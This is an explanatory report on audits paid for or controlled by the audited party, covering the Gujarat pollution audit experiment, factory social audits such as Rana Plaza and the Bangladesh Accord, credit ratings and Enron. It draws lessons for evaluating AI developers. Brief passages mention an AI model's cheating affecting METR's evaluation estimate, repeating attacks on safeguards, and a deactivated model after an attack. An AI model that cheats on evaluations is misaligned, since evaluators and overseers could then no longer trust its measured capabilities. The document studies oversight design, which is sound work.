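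The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on honesty. The emissions result depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary system with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and among those that did file, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues suspect that very dirty plants in the ordinary system tended not to file, which would make the filers look cleaner than the group as a whole.

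### Which change made the difference

The researchers chose at random which plants got the new terms, so they can be fairly confident that the package as a whole made auditors more honest. But the random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the researchers don't know how much each part contributed.

The parts probably need each other. If nobody checks the work, auditors can take a higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business, even when someone repeats a fifth of the measurements. And an auditor assigned at random still has a reason to skip laboratory tests if the fee doesn't cover them.

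The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so its effect is a little easier to isolate. Reported pollution under the new terms had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonus began. There was no similar jump in the ordinary system. But any of three other changes made at the same time might account for some of the jump. The researchers showed auditors how accurate they had been in the first year and made a new random allocation, and the number of audit firms working under the new terms rose from 18 to 27.

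There is also tentative evidence that back-checks alone make reporting more accurate. Audit firms that had just had an unexpected back-check at a plant in the ordinary system reported more accurately at other plants in that system.

The new terms probably did not work just by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new terms than at one under the old terms. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, because far fewer plants had both an audit reading and a back-check.

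The experiment didn't test payment by itself, so it doesn't prove that companies shouldn't pay their auditors, although people often cite it as proof. A plant has little influence over an auditor it didn't choose and can't dismiss, even if it pays the auditor a fixed fee. If plants chose their auditors, the auditors would still want to please them, even when paid from a central pool. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays, though the experiment can't confirm that either.

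### How far the lesson reaches

Pollution is unusually easy to audit. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, the law sets limits for the readings, and the regulator can shut a plant down. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Duflo and colleagues believe auditors have poor incentives wherever the audited company hires them, but caution that their results may not carry over to other industries.

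Many safety claims about AI have no agreed measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how it scored cheating. If a second evaluator had back-checked the estimate using another scoring rule, the difference between their results would not have shown whether either was honest. Paying evaluators to agree with back-checks could even make matters worse, because they might all adopt the same method, including its mistakes.

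Narrower claims about AI are easier to check. A second team could repeat a known attack on a safeguard, or look for transcripts missing from a set the company handed over. A developer can also store an exact copy of a model, whereas smoke has changed by the time the next engineer arrives. The developer would have to keep that copy and let the second team use it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had deactivated the main model before the investigators could question it.

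Random assignment and fixed fees are easier to transfer to AI audits because they don't depend on an agreed measure. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when audits are complex. Paying the auditors of AI developers from a pooled fund would copy only one part of the Gujarat package.

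### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but a court had ordered the audit scheme and did not agree to the changes until 2015. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, announced that the board would assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked. The board fully implemented only the random assignment. As of 2019, according to 3ie, its officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements.

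| | Ordinary system | Experiment, 2009–2010 | System from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The board's software, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate | The plant, at a fixed price |
| On-site back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None as of 2019 |

The 80% fall in false reporting therefore came from a stronger package than the one Gujarat adopted. No official told 3ie why the back-checks were missing, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. The researchers tentatively estimate that the full package costs about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution is about $7,300.

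India's national audit office, the CAG, reviewed the scheme in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022). It confirmed that the board was still assigning auditors every year, but criticised it for keeping the environmental information from the public. The audit reports also lacked data on chimney emissions, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*. Without that data, even an honest auditor's report is of little use in controlling smoke. Since residents couldn't read the reports, they had to trust the board to notice a bad one and act on it.

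Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model but did not adopt it. Some of the same researchers later worked with the board on a pollution permit market in Surat that relied on devices sending live readings from chimneys. According to J-PAL, factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those outside it. Live readings reduce the need for honest auditors, but someone still has to check that nobody tampers with the devices.

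In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental audits. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil-service candidates, lists random assignment of auditors among the main features. But Mongabay India (2025) reports that industries can also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance. If regulators accept those reports in place of their own inspections, plants will again choose their own auditors. Regulators may well be tempted to accept them, because nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant.

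## Factory audits paid for by brands and suppliers

Clothing brands began writing codes of conduct for their suppliers in the late 1990s, when campaigners and journalists were exposing sweatshops, as Doorey recounts in *Lost in Translation* (2025). Brands buy social audits, which are private inspections to see whether a supplier follows such a code. Auditors check, for example, whether a factory employs children, pays for overtime or lets supervisors harass workers. These things are much harder to check twice than smoke in Gujarat, where a second engineer could climb the same chimney and measure it again.

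An auditors' association puts the audit industry's revenue at more than $300 million a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). The report draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from suppliers and brands. Human Rights Watch campaigns on the subject and kept most of its interviewees anonymous, so their accounts are better evidence of how audits go wrong than of how often they do.

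### A day or two at the factory

A brand can commission an audit or tell its supplier to arrange one. Human Rights Watch cites an academic analysis of a large supplier to 70 brands. In nearly half the cases, the brand required the factory to pay the auditors, and an audit cost between $645 and $3,700. Either way, a company that wants the purchase order to go ahead usually pays for the audit.

These audits are short. Sedex, a membership organisation with a widely used audit format called SMETA, allows one to five auditor-days, with five for factories that have more than 2,000 workers. (Two auditors working for two days use four auditor-days.) In that time, auditors have to cover wages, working hours, safety, child labour and often the environment.

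ECCHR's *More for show than safety* describes the typical audit procedure of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a group of companies with a shared code of conduct. ECCHR is a legal organisation in Berlin that represents victims of human rights abuses. The factory first fills in a questionnaire about itself. The auditors then hold an opening meeting, look round the site, interview managers and workers, go through the files and hold a closing meeting. If they find problems, the factory is supposed to fix them before a further visit.

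Factories often know the date of the visit, or at least the range of dates. One auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that consultants help them prepare, especially in China, by coaching workers and doctoring records. The consultants also make sure the factory clears blocked exits and unlocks certain doors while the auditors are there.

Most interviews with workers take place inside the factory. Only 10% of 250 large fashion brands said in a 2020 survey that their audits included interviews elsewhere. Some managers warn workers that they will lose their jobs if the audit goes badly, and this may well be true if the brand cancels its orders. An auditor who works in Thailand and Myanmar said that when workers deny doing any overtime, he asks whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday, to find out if they were working that day.

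Auditing firms send their reports to whoever paid for the audit, sometimes after removing the worst findings. An auditor in Myanmar wrote up more than 20 findings for a Japanese brand, but her supervisor returned the report with nine and told her that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found that a factory in Thailand was testing workers for pregnancy, and his team leader told him to put this in an email and leave it out of the report. In both cases the brand paid for the audit, and a brand that needs its order on time may want a pass as much as the factory does.

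Longer investigations can find much more. Human Rights Watch describes one at an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff-days, included interviews away from the factories and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. According to the expert who took part, brands pay for this kind of work only when a scandal reaches the front page or the United States threatens to ban imports.

### Ali Enterprises

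On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by a non-profit organisation. Some of the workers died because locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) calls these clear violations of the standard.

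Fire safety was therefore within the scope of the audit. RINA (2018) replied to its critics that it had carried out a two-stage audit with a satisfactory result, and that the factory had complied with SA8000 at the time. It argued that conditions must have changed in the two months between its assessment and the fire. According to OECD Watch, a network that follows such cases, the complainants argue that RINA should have noticed child labour, forced overtime and inadequate fire systems.

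RINA's account is possible, since anyone can lock a door in seconds. It explains the barred windows less well, although somebody could have fitted the bars in two months. Even if RINA is right, its certificate was of little use to a buyer, because factory certificates typically last between six months and three years and this one would have become inaccurate in less than a month.

Buyers could learn that the factory had passed but not how the auditors had checked the exits. The organisations behind SA8000 publish the names of certified factories and the firms that certified them, but as of 2022 they did not publish the audit reports. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups critical of RINA, argues that by issuing the certificate RINA had guaranteed the factory was safe.

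In 2018 survivors, unions and campaigners took the case to Italy's National Contact Point. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run these offices, which can mediate and make recommendations but can't order a company to do anything. The complaint also named a RINA subcontractor, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018).

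In 2019, the complainants signed a settlement reached through mediation, but RINA did not, according to the OECD. The settlement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. In December 2020, the Italian National Contact Point recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without accepting liability, and take more care in high-risk countries. An Italian trade union confederation asked the contact point to publish the conciliator's report, but RINA refused consent, according to the contact point's *Italy* (2020). RINA (2021) wrote that it would arrange scholarships for children at Pakistani schools.

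A criminal complaint against RINA in Italy ended without a finding of liability, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions. In 2019, a German court dismissed the families' suit against the factory's main customer, the discount chain KiK, because they had filed it too late. KiK had already paid compensation. In 2020, a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, but the convictions don't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

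### Rana Plaza

Seven months after the Karachi fire, in April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing 1,130 people and injuring another 2,520. At least two auditing firms had visited garment factories in the building, but neither had the job of checking whether it was structurally sound.

In June 2012, TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited Phantom Apparel, a factory on one of the building's floors, through an affiliate in India. The audit, ordered by a BSCI member, covered working conditions, but ECCHR points out that the report also described the building's construction quality as good. If the auditors weren't qualified to judge this, they should have left it out. ECCHR also accuses them of missing child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women. The factory's workers could not look up the results, which BSCI puts in a database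 for its members, including other companies that bought from the factory.

ECCHR and others complained to Germany's National Contact Point in 2016. Mediation failed because the two sides disagreed too much about social audits, according to the OECD. In its 2018 closing statement, the contact point accepted that the audit had not covered the building's structure, and found no evidence that auditors without engineering training could have recognised the danger. TÜV Rheinland's press release *Bangladesh* (2018) presents these findings as an exoneration. But the contact point also proposed further talks about publishing audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018).

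The other firm, Bureau Veritas of France, audited a supplier called New Wave in 2011 and 2012 for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Loblaw could have ordered a check of the structure but chose what Bureau Veritas called its basic audit. The auditors reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code, some major. For instance, New Wave had failed or refused to produce its business licence. The auditors also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of illegally built floors that jutted out over the original building. According to Doorey, Loblaw did not follow up on any of the violations.

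The auditors had recorded a warning sign, but interpreting it wasn't their job. A union or an engineer who saw those photographs might have asked whether the columns below could support the extra floors and heavy machinery, but the report went to Loblaw. Leaving structural integrity out of the audits is hard to excuse, because two garment factories in similar buildings had collapsed in Bangladesh in 2005 and 2006, killing 87 people. Loblaw's executive chairman admitted afterwards that workers had faced "unacceptable risk" because the audits didn't cover it.

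Victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario for $2 billion. In 2017 a judge dismissed the case without a trial and ordered the plaintiffs to pay C$1.35 million towards Loblaw's costs and nearly C$1 million towards Bureau Veritas's. He praised Loblaw for having a programme of codes and audits, and thought the law should encourage other companies to adopt one. Doorey objects that this rewards window-dressing, since Loblaw had ignored its auditors' findings.

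The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in December 2018. It held that the law of Bangladesh applied, that most of the claims were too late and that the rest were bound to fail (Conflict of Laws, *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*). The court found that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty to inspect the structure because it had never undertaken to do so (Law Times, *No duty of care on service provider to third party*). The plaintiffs tried to take the case to the Supreme Court of Canada but failed in 2019.

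The ruling sensibly doesn't punish auditors for skipping work they weren't asked to do, but it also means that an auditor is responsible for less when its client asks it to examine less. The client can still mention the audit in its annual report. As tests of whether Rana Plaza was a safe place to work, these audits had a false-pass rate close to 100%, regardless of any effect they had on overtime or toilets.

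### Counting violations

Two disasters can't show how audits usually perform, because disaster investigations don't examine the audits of other factories. Short and colleagues studied records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One of the world's largest social auditing companies gave them the records on condition that they not name it.

Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare a factory's results under different auditors. They counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, including child labour, underpayment, excessive hours and a checklist of safety faults, so they left out violations of the right to form a union. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

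| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, rather than all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, rather than all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The visit is unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

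These effects multiply in the researchers' model, so a supplier-funded audit by an all-male team with a returning member would record about 17% fewer violations than a buyer-funded audit by a mixed team of newcomers. The auditing company said it assigned people mainly by language and availability. That makes it less likely that the teams recording fewer violations were sent to factories that had fewer, but the assignment was not random.

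Many of the factories have mostly female workers and male managers, and auditors told the researchers that the workers speak more openly to women, which may explain the finding about women. Returning auditors seem to find less, possibly because they have become friends with the managers or because they look in the same places again. Auditing firms like to send the same people back because they work faster in a factory they know, which makes the audit cheaper.

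The 8% difference can't be compared directly with the roughly 80% cut in false reporting in the Gujarat experiment, which tested a package of reforms. Short and colleagues compared audits paid for by buyers with audits paid for by suppliers, and both have an interest in the result. The study had no audits paid for by anyone else and no back-checks, so it couldn't measure how many violations both groups missed. If one team records six violations and another records seven, both may have missed another twenty.

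The weak result for unannounced visits is surprising, given how much auditors complain about advance notice. Notice probably matters more for some violations than for others. A factory needs warning to unlock a door or send children home before auditors arrive, but it can show them false records without warning if it keeps a second set of books every month.

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, and Jinsun Bae analysed 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of their results, the auditors found very little child labour, forced labour, discrimination or harassment. They recorded an average of fewer than 0.1 forced labour violations per audit, and the figure had been falling since 2016. Kuruvilla and Bae suspect that one or two days is too short to find such abuses, though the low figures could also mean that the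 abuses are rare.

Kuruvilla also found that almost a third of more than 40,000 audits were falsified, according to ICIJ's *Audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail, investigation finds*. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, doesn't make clear whether factories or auditors were to blame. Some factories do falsify records. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates labour abuses, looked into 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, and found falsified documents, workers coached to lie and managers who hid people they employed illegally.

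### What workers say when nobody is watching

The clearest evidence of what auditors miss comes from ELEVATE, a firm that offers both social audits and a survey that workers answer on their phones. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported sexual harassment, but at the same kind of factory, ELEVATE's auditors found inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment, in only 0.8% of social audits. In Bangladesh, the figures were 30% and 0.18%, though the survey there also counted workers who had witnessed harassment.

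One of the two Indian percentages is a share of workers and the other a share of audits, but they still allow a rough estimate. Suppose the factories are of similar size and the survey covered the same sort of factory as the audits. Harassment would affect the fewest factories if every worker in some factories had suffered it and nobody in the others had. Even then, 28% of factories would be affected. The audits detected harassment in 0.8%, so they missed it in at least about 97% of the affected factories.

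A clean audit would then be at most 1.03 times as likely at a factory without harassment as at one with it. Harassment is surely spread over many more factories, which would make the audits look even worse. ELEVATE itself wrote in 2019 that social audits are not designed to capture sensitive abuses such as forced labour and harassment.

Some of the people who know most have left the factory before the auditors arrive. An auditor in Indonesia told Human Rights Watch he had heard that managers were ending the contracts of pregnant workers. He couldn't confirm it because the women had already gone, and it didn't appear in his findings. He would have needed names, addresses and several more days to find them.

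This doesn't mean every audit should begin with a survey, since a phone survey can't measure the width of a fire exit and managers can coach workers on what to type. But asking workers about abuse by supervisors is far more informative in private than in a meeting room the manager provided. The Apollo evaluators at OpenAI, who can speak only to employees the company has approved, may face a milder version of this problem.

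Workers seldom have much say over the standards either. MSI Integrity, a non-profit, spent about ten years studying 40 international initiatives in which companies and other groups jointly set standards for business. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it concluded that these initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people's rights. Few gave the people whose rights were at stake a seat on the governing body. Campaign groups often had seats, but campaigners in another country don't necessarily know about dangers inside a particular factory, such as locked stairs.

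### Reports that few people can read

A brand can publicise a supplier's certificate without publishing the audit report. As of 2022, neither of the big international programmes, Sedex and BSCI, published its reports or even the names of the factories it covered. Sedex's reports carry a disclaimer that the audit "does not confirm" that a factory complies with laws or industry standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh social audits certifications totally inadequate in monitoring threats to workers*. Sedex would not commit to putting the disclaimer on its website, so the people who most needed the warning were unlikely to see it.

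Publishing audit reports would let workers correct mistakes and would expose careless auditors. If a report states that a factory has a working alarm on every floor, the people who work there know whether that is true, and a local union can check later whether the owner has made promised repairs. One auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that his firm would spend longer checking its information if it had to publish every report, though he also expected more disclaimers. Audit firms might also leave out awkward findings to avoid libel suits. Workers could be in danger if managers recognised their words, so auditors would need to keep interviews confidential even if they published the rest.

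Brands do not always read audit reports or act on the problems they are told about. An auditor in Myanmar met someone from a brand a year after auditing one of its suppliers and realised that nobody at the brand had read her report. When Transparentem found signs of forced labour at eight garment factories in Malaysia, it contacted 46 brands that bought from them. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money to repay the fees that migrant workers had paid to get their jobs.

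Audits usually exclude the brand's own conduct as well. The same auditor in Myanmar found workers doing excessive overtime, which managers blamed on tight delivery dates. She tried to add a few lines about this under "Observations", but her supervisor removed them. A brand can therefore pay for an audit report that records overtime as the factory's fault even when the brand's orders caused it.

### What a cheap audit is good for

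Auditing firms and brands can reply that most audits were never meant to be investigations. An inspector with a checklist can spot a blocked aisle, an empty first-aid box or a missing evacuation plan within hours, for perhaps a thousand dollars. A brand with 2,000 suppliers can't devote 100 staff-days to each. Governments in many of the countries where suppliers operate have too few inspectors, so without private audits many factories might not be inspected.

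The data offer some support for this. Short and colleagues controlled for whether an auditor who had been there before came back, and found that, compared with a factory's first audit, its second found about 0.9 fewer violations, its third 2.2 fewer and its fourth 2.8 fewer. The fall is consistent both with factories fixing the faults that auditors pointed out and with factories learning how to pass, and without back-checks nobody can tell how much each contributed.

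The optimistic reading is fairly convincing for physical faults, because putting up emergency lights, for example, is cheap and hardly more trouble than faking them. It is less convincing for wages, where an owner caught underpaying once can either pay more every month or pay a bookkeeper to hide the shortfall. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes and monitoring are more likely to accompany real improvements, which suggests that an audit alone is not enough.

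Bureau Veritas's work at New Wave fits the same pattern. Its basic audits in 2011 and 2012 found 30 violations and produced photographs of illegally built floors. These findings were useful, but the client did nothing about them, so the money was wasted. An ordinary social audit is therefore reasonable evidence about exits, lights and toilets on the day of the visit, but it is useful only if someone acts on it. It is very poor evidence that a factory has no forced labour or harassment, and a certificate that covers both kinds of claim makes the claims about forced labour and harassment seem more credible than they are.

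### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, many brands accepted a different arrangement, the May 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a five-year contract between clothing companies and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Short and colleagues describe it as a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on making suppliers' factories safer. More than 200 companies eventually signed.

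| | Ordinary social audit | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The brand or the supplier | A joint body of brands and unions |
| Who pays | The brand or the supplier, audit by audit | Brands, in proportion to how much they buy from Bangladesh |
| What the audit covers | A code of conduct, usually without the building's structure | Fire, electrical and structural safety |
| What the auditor can examine | Whatever is on view in a day or two, plus the factory's records | The building itself, with engineers to assess it |
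| Who sees the report | The client, or members of the programme | Everyone |
| How workers are heard | Interviews, mostly inside the factory | Union votes on the governing body and a complaints procedure |
| Who checks the auditor | Usually nobody | Unions, brands and anyone else who reads the reports |

Brands and unions had equal votes on the Accord's steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Engineers inspected each factory, and the Accord published their findings along with a repair plan and deadlines. If a factory refused to make repairs, all the brands had to stop buying from it. In return, the brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, through loans, better prices or other means.

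The unions could enforce these promises. They took two brands to arbitration for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired in time, and both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The victims of Rana Plaza had no such contract when they sued Loblaw.

The industry still paid for the Accord's inspections. But an individual brand couldn't pick a lenient inspector, narrow the scope or keep a bad report to itself, and a factory owner couldn't avoid the requirements by finding a less demanding member brand to supply. The Accord therefore suggests that an industry can fund strict inspections if it gives up control over how they are done. However, it differs from ordinary audits in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences mattered most.

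The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with about two million workers. By early 2019, it reported that factories had corrected about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, including missing fire doors, unsafe wiring and overloaded floors. These are the Accord's own figures, but it published them factory by factory, so workers and unions could challenge them. Unlike in Gujarat, there was no comparison group, and the government and a separate group of mainly North American brands were inspecting factories during the same years, so the Accord can't be credited with all of the improvement in safety.

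The Accord was also slow. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and some of the most expensive work, such as installing fire alarms and sprinklers, took years longer than planned. Factory owners complained that foreign brands demanded costly repairs while continuing to push down prices. Others objected that foreign companies and unions were doing the Bangladeshi state's job. The Accord never inspected small subcontractors that didn't supply the brands openly, and these may well have been the most dangerous workplaces. It also had little to do with wages or harassment, which engineering inspections can't assess.

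In 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. The owners have to pay for repairs and can reasonably expect to be heard, but they now help govern the inspectors who visit their own factories, which they could not do under the original Accord.

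## Credit ratings and company accounts

Under the Bangladesh Accord, clothing brands paid for inspections that no single brand could control. In finance, the party being examined has paid for the examination for decades and has usually kept more control over it. Companies that borrow on the bond market pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate their debt, and companies listed on a stock exchange pay accountants to audit their books. Investors rely on ratings and audits in much the same way, although a rating is strictly the agency's own opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, not a check of a statement the borrower has made.

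### How borrowers came to pay for ratings

John Moody published the first ratings of securities in 1909, in a book he sold to investors. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that his ratings changed bond yields, the returns investors receive at the market price. No law required anyone to use ratings at the time, so yields probably moved because investors learned something from the ratings.

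The agencies sold their ratings in books, but investors who hadn't bought the books could get the ratings from investors who had, according to Financial History (2015). Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Issuers had a reason to pay because a well-rated bond sells at a lower interest rate. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few agencies it recognised. Those agencies' ratings then had a regulatory use, whether or not investors found them accurate.

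### S&P before and after 1974

For four years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this period as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A recession or a new law would probably have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison removes most influences other than S&P's switch to charging issuers.

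While investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings reduced issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

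A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same two switches but found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. One possible reason is that a paying borrower shows the agency private forecasts, and that S&P had been too harsh without them.

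The pattern among weaker borrowers fits both explanations. They have the most to gain from leniency, and their published accounts may leave the most out. It is harder to see why private information would matter more for bonds with higher fees, unless large borrowers have more of it. Leniency probably caused some of the rise, but the comparison can't show how much. It also can't fully separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, because an issuer who pays an agency can threaten to stop.

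Defenders of letting issuers pay for ratings argue that no single fee is worth an agency's reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument and cites several papers that found the source of payment affects ratings anyway. Customers can also reward agencies for higher ratings. When Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, recalibrated their ratings of American municipal bonds, their clients got higher ratings and paid lower yields. The two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share, according to *Do rating agencies benefit*. The new ratings may well have been more accurate than the old ones, but an agency would have learned that higher ratings bring in business even if they had been less accurate.

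### Shopping for ratings on mortgage securities

A company with one bond to sell has little bargaining power with a credit rating agency. The banks that turned home loans into securities before 2008 had much more, because they kept bringing the agencies lucrative new deals.

A bank would gather thousands of loans into a pool and sell claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it had lost everything. An agency's model determined how large the lower layers had to be for the top layer to get a triple-A rating, the highest grade. Suppose the pool is worth $500 million, and one agency requires 20% of it to be below the top layer while another accepts 15%. The bank can sell $400 million as triple-A with the first agency and $425 million with the second.

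The bank could show its plan to several agencies and hire the one that offered the most generous rating. Investors saw that rating and usually never learned that the bank had turned down a stricter agency. This is equivalent to shopping for an auditor and withholding the adverse reports. Agencies that knew they were competing also had a reason to relax their standards. Richard Michalek, who had worked at Moody's, said in 2010 that the threat of losing business "absolutely tilted the balance away from an independent arbiter of risk". Other Moody's employees told Congress that the firm had paid more attention to revenue and market share after it sold shares to the public.

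In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Not all of the downgraded securities defaulted, but investors had bought them as some of the safest assets available.

Rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of debt earned them the most, according to a summary by the journal Review of Finance. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from mortgage securities and similar products as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 this had reversed. The agencies could say they made an honest mistake, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country. That explains why mortgage ratings in particular were too high, but not the broader pattern.

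Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but doubts that banning issuer payment would make them accurate. An agency with a guaranteed fee has little reason to work hard. The Gujarat researchers addressed this problem with back-checks and a bonus for accuracy.

### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron, a Texan energy company, hid debts in partnerships it had set up and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it might have lost both fees.

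Contrary to the reputation argument, Andersen did not stand firm, although its reputation was worth far more than $52 million. The reputation belonged to the whole firm, while the partners who dealt with Enron depended on one client. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the American audit regulator, reviewed the case in a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He said critics found that partners had stronger financial incentives of their own and that local offices had become harder to control. Even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm did not reliably insist on it. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents.

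### The 2002 reforms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their own auditors but took much of the control over the audit away from the managers who prepare the figures. An audit committee of independent directors, who still work for the company, now hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. The White House accord also calls for a board committee at AI developers.

Auditors can't sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations or the design of its financial systems, and the committee has to approve most other services. The partner in charge must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay for decades, so rotation helps with personal friendships but not with the firm's wish to keep the client. In Short and colleagues' factory data, returning auditors recorded slightly fewer violations, which suggests that bringing in new auditors has some value.

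Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Its main income is a levy on the companies and brokers whose audits it oversees. SEC (2026) puts this year's levy at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. So the industry finances its inspectors, much as clothing brands financed the Accord's, but no company can withhold its share over a finding it dislikes. Because the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, the inspectors are more exposed to pressure from politicians than from the industry that funds them.

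Another American rule discourages companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the departing auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with what the company said. A bank that rejected a strict rating agency did not have to disclose that it had done so.

### What the inspectors look for

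The PCAOB inspects every year the audit firms with at least 100 listed clients, and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes more than 150 reports annually, according to George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky and a few at random, then go through the auditor's files.

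The most serious category of finding by PCAOB inspectors, Part I.A, means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. It doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on the accounting firm Deloitte. Unlike the back-checkers in Gujarat, PCAOB inspectors don't repeat the auditor's checks, for example by recounting the stock in a warehouse. The finding still matters because an approval without enough evidence is mostly reassurance.

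Inspectors' criticisms of a firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. In March 2026 the PCAOB published withheld parts of an earlier report because KPMG had missed this deadline. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also means that investors may rely on a firm's audits for a year, or indefinitely, without knowing about faults that affected all of them.

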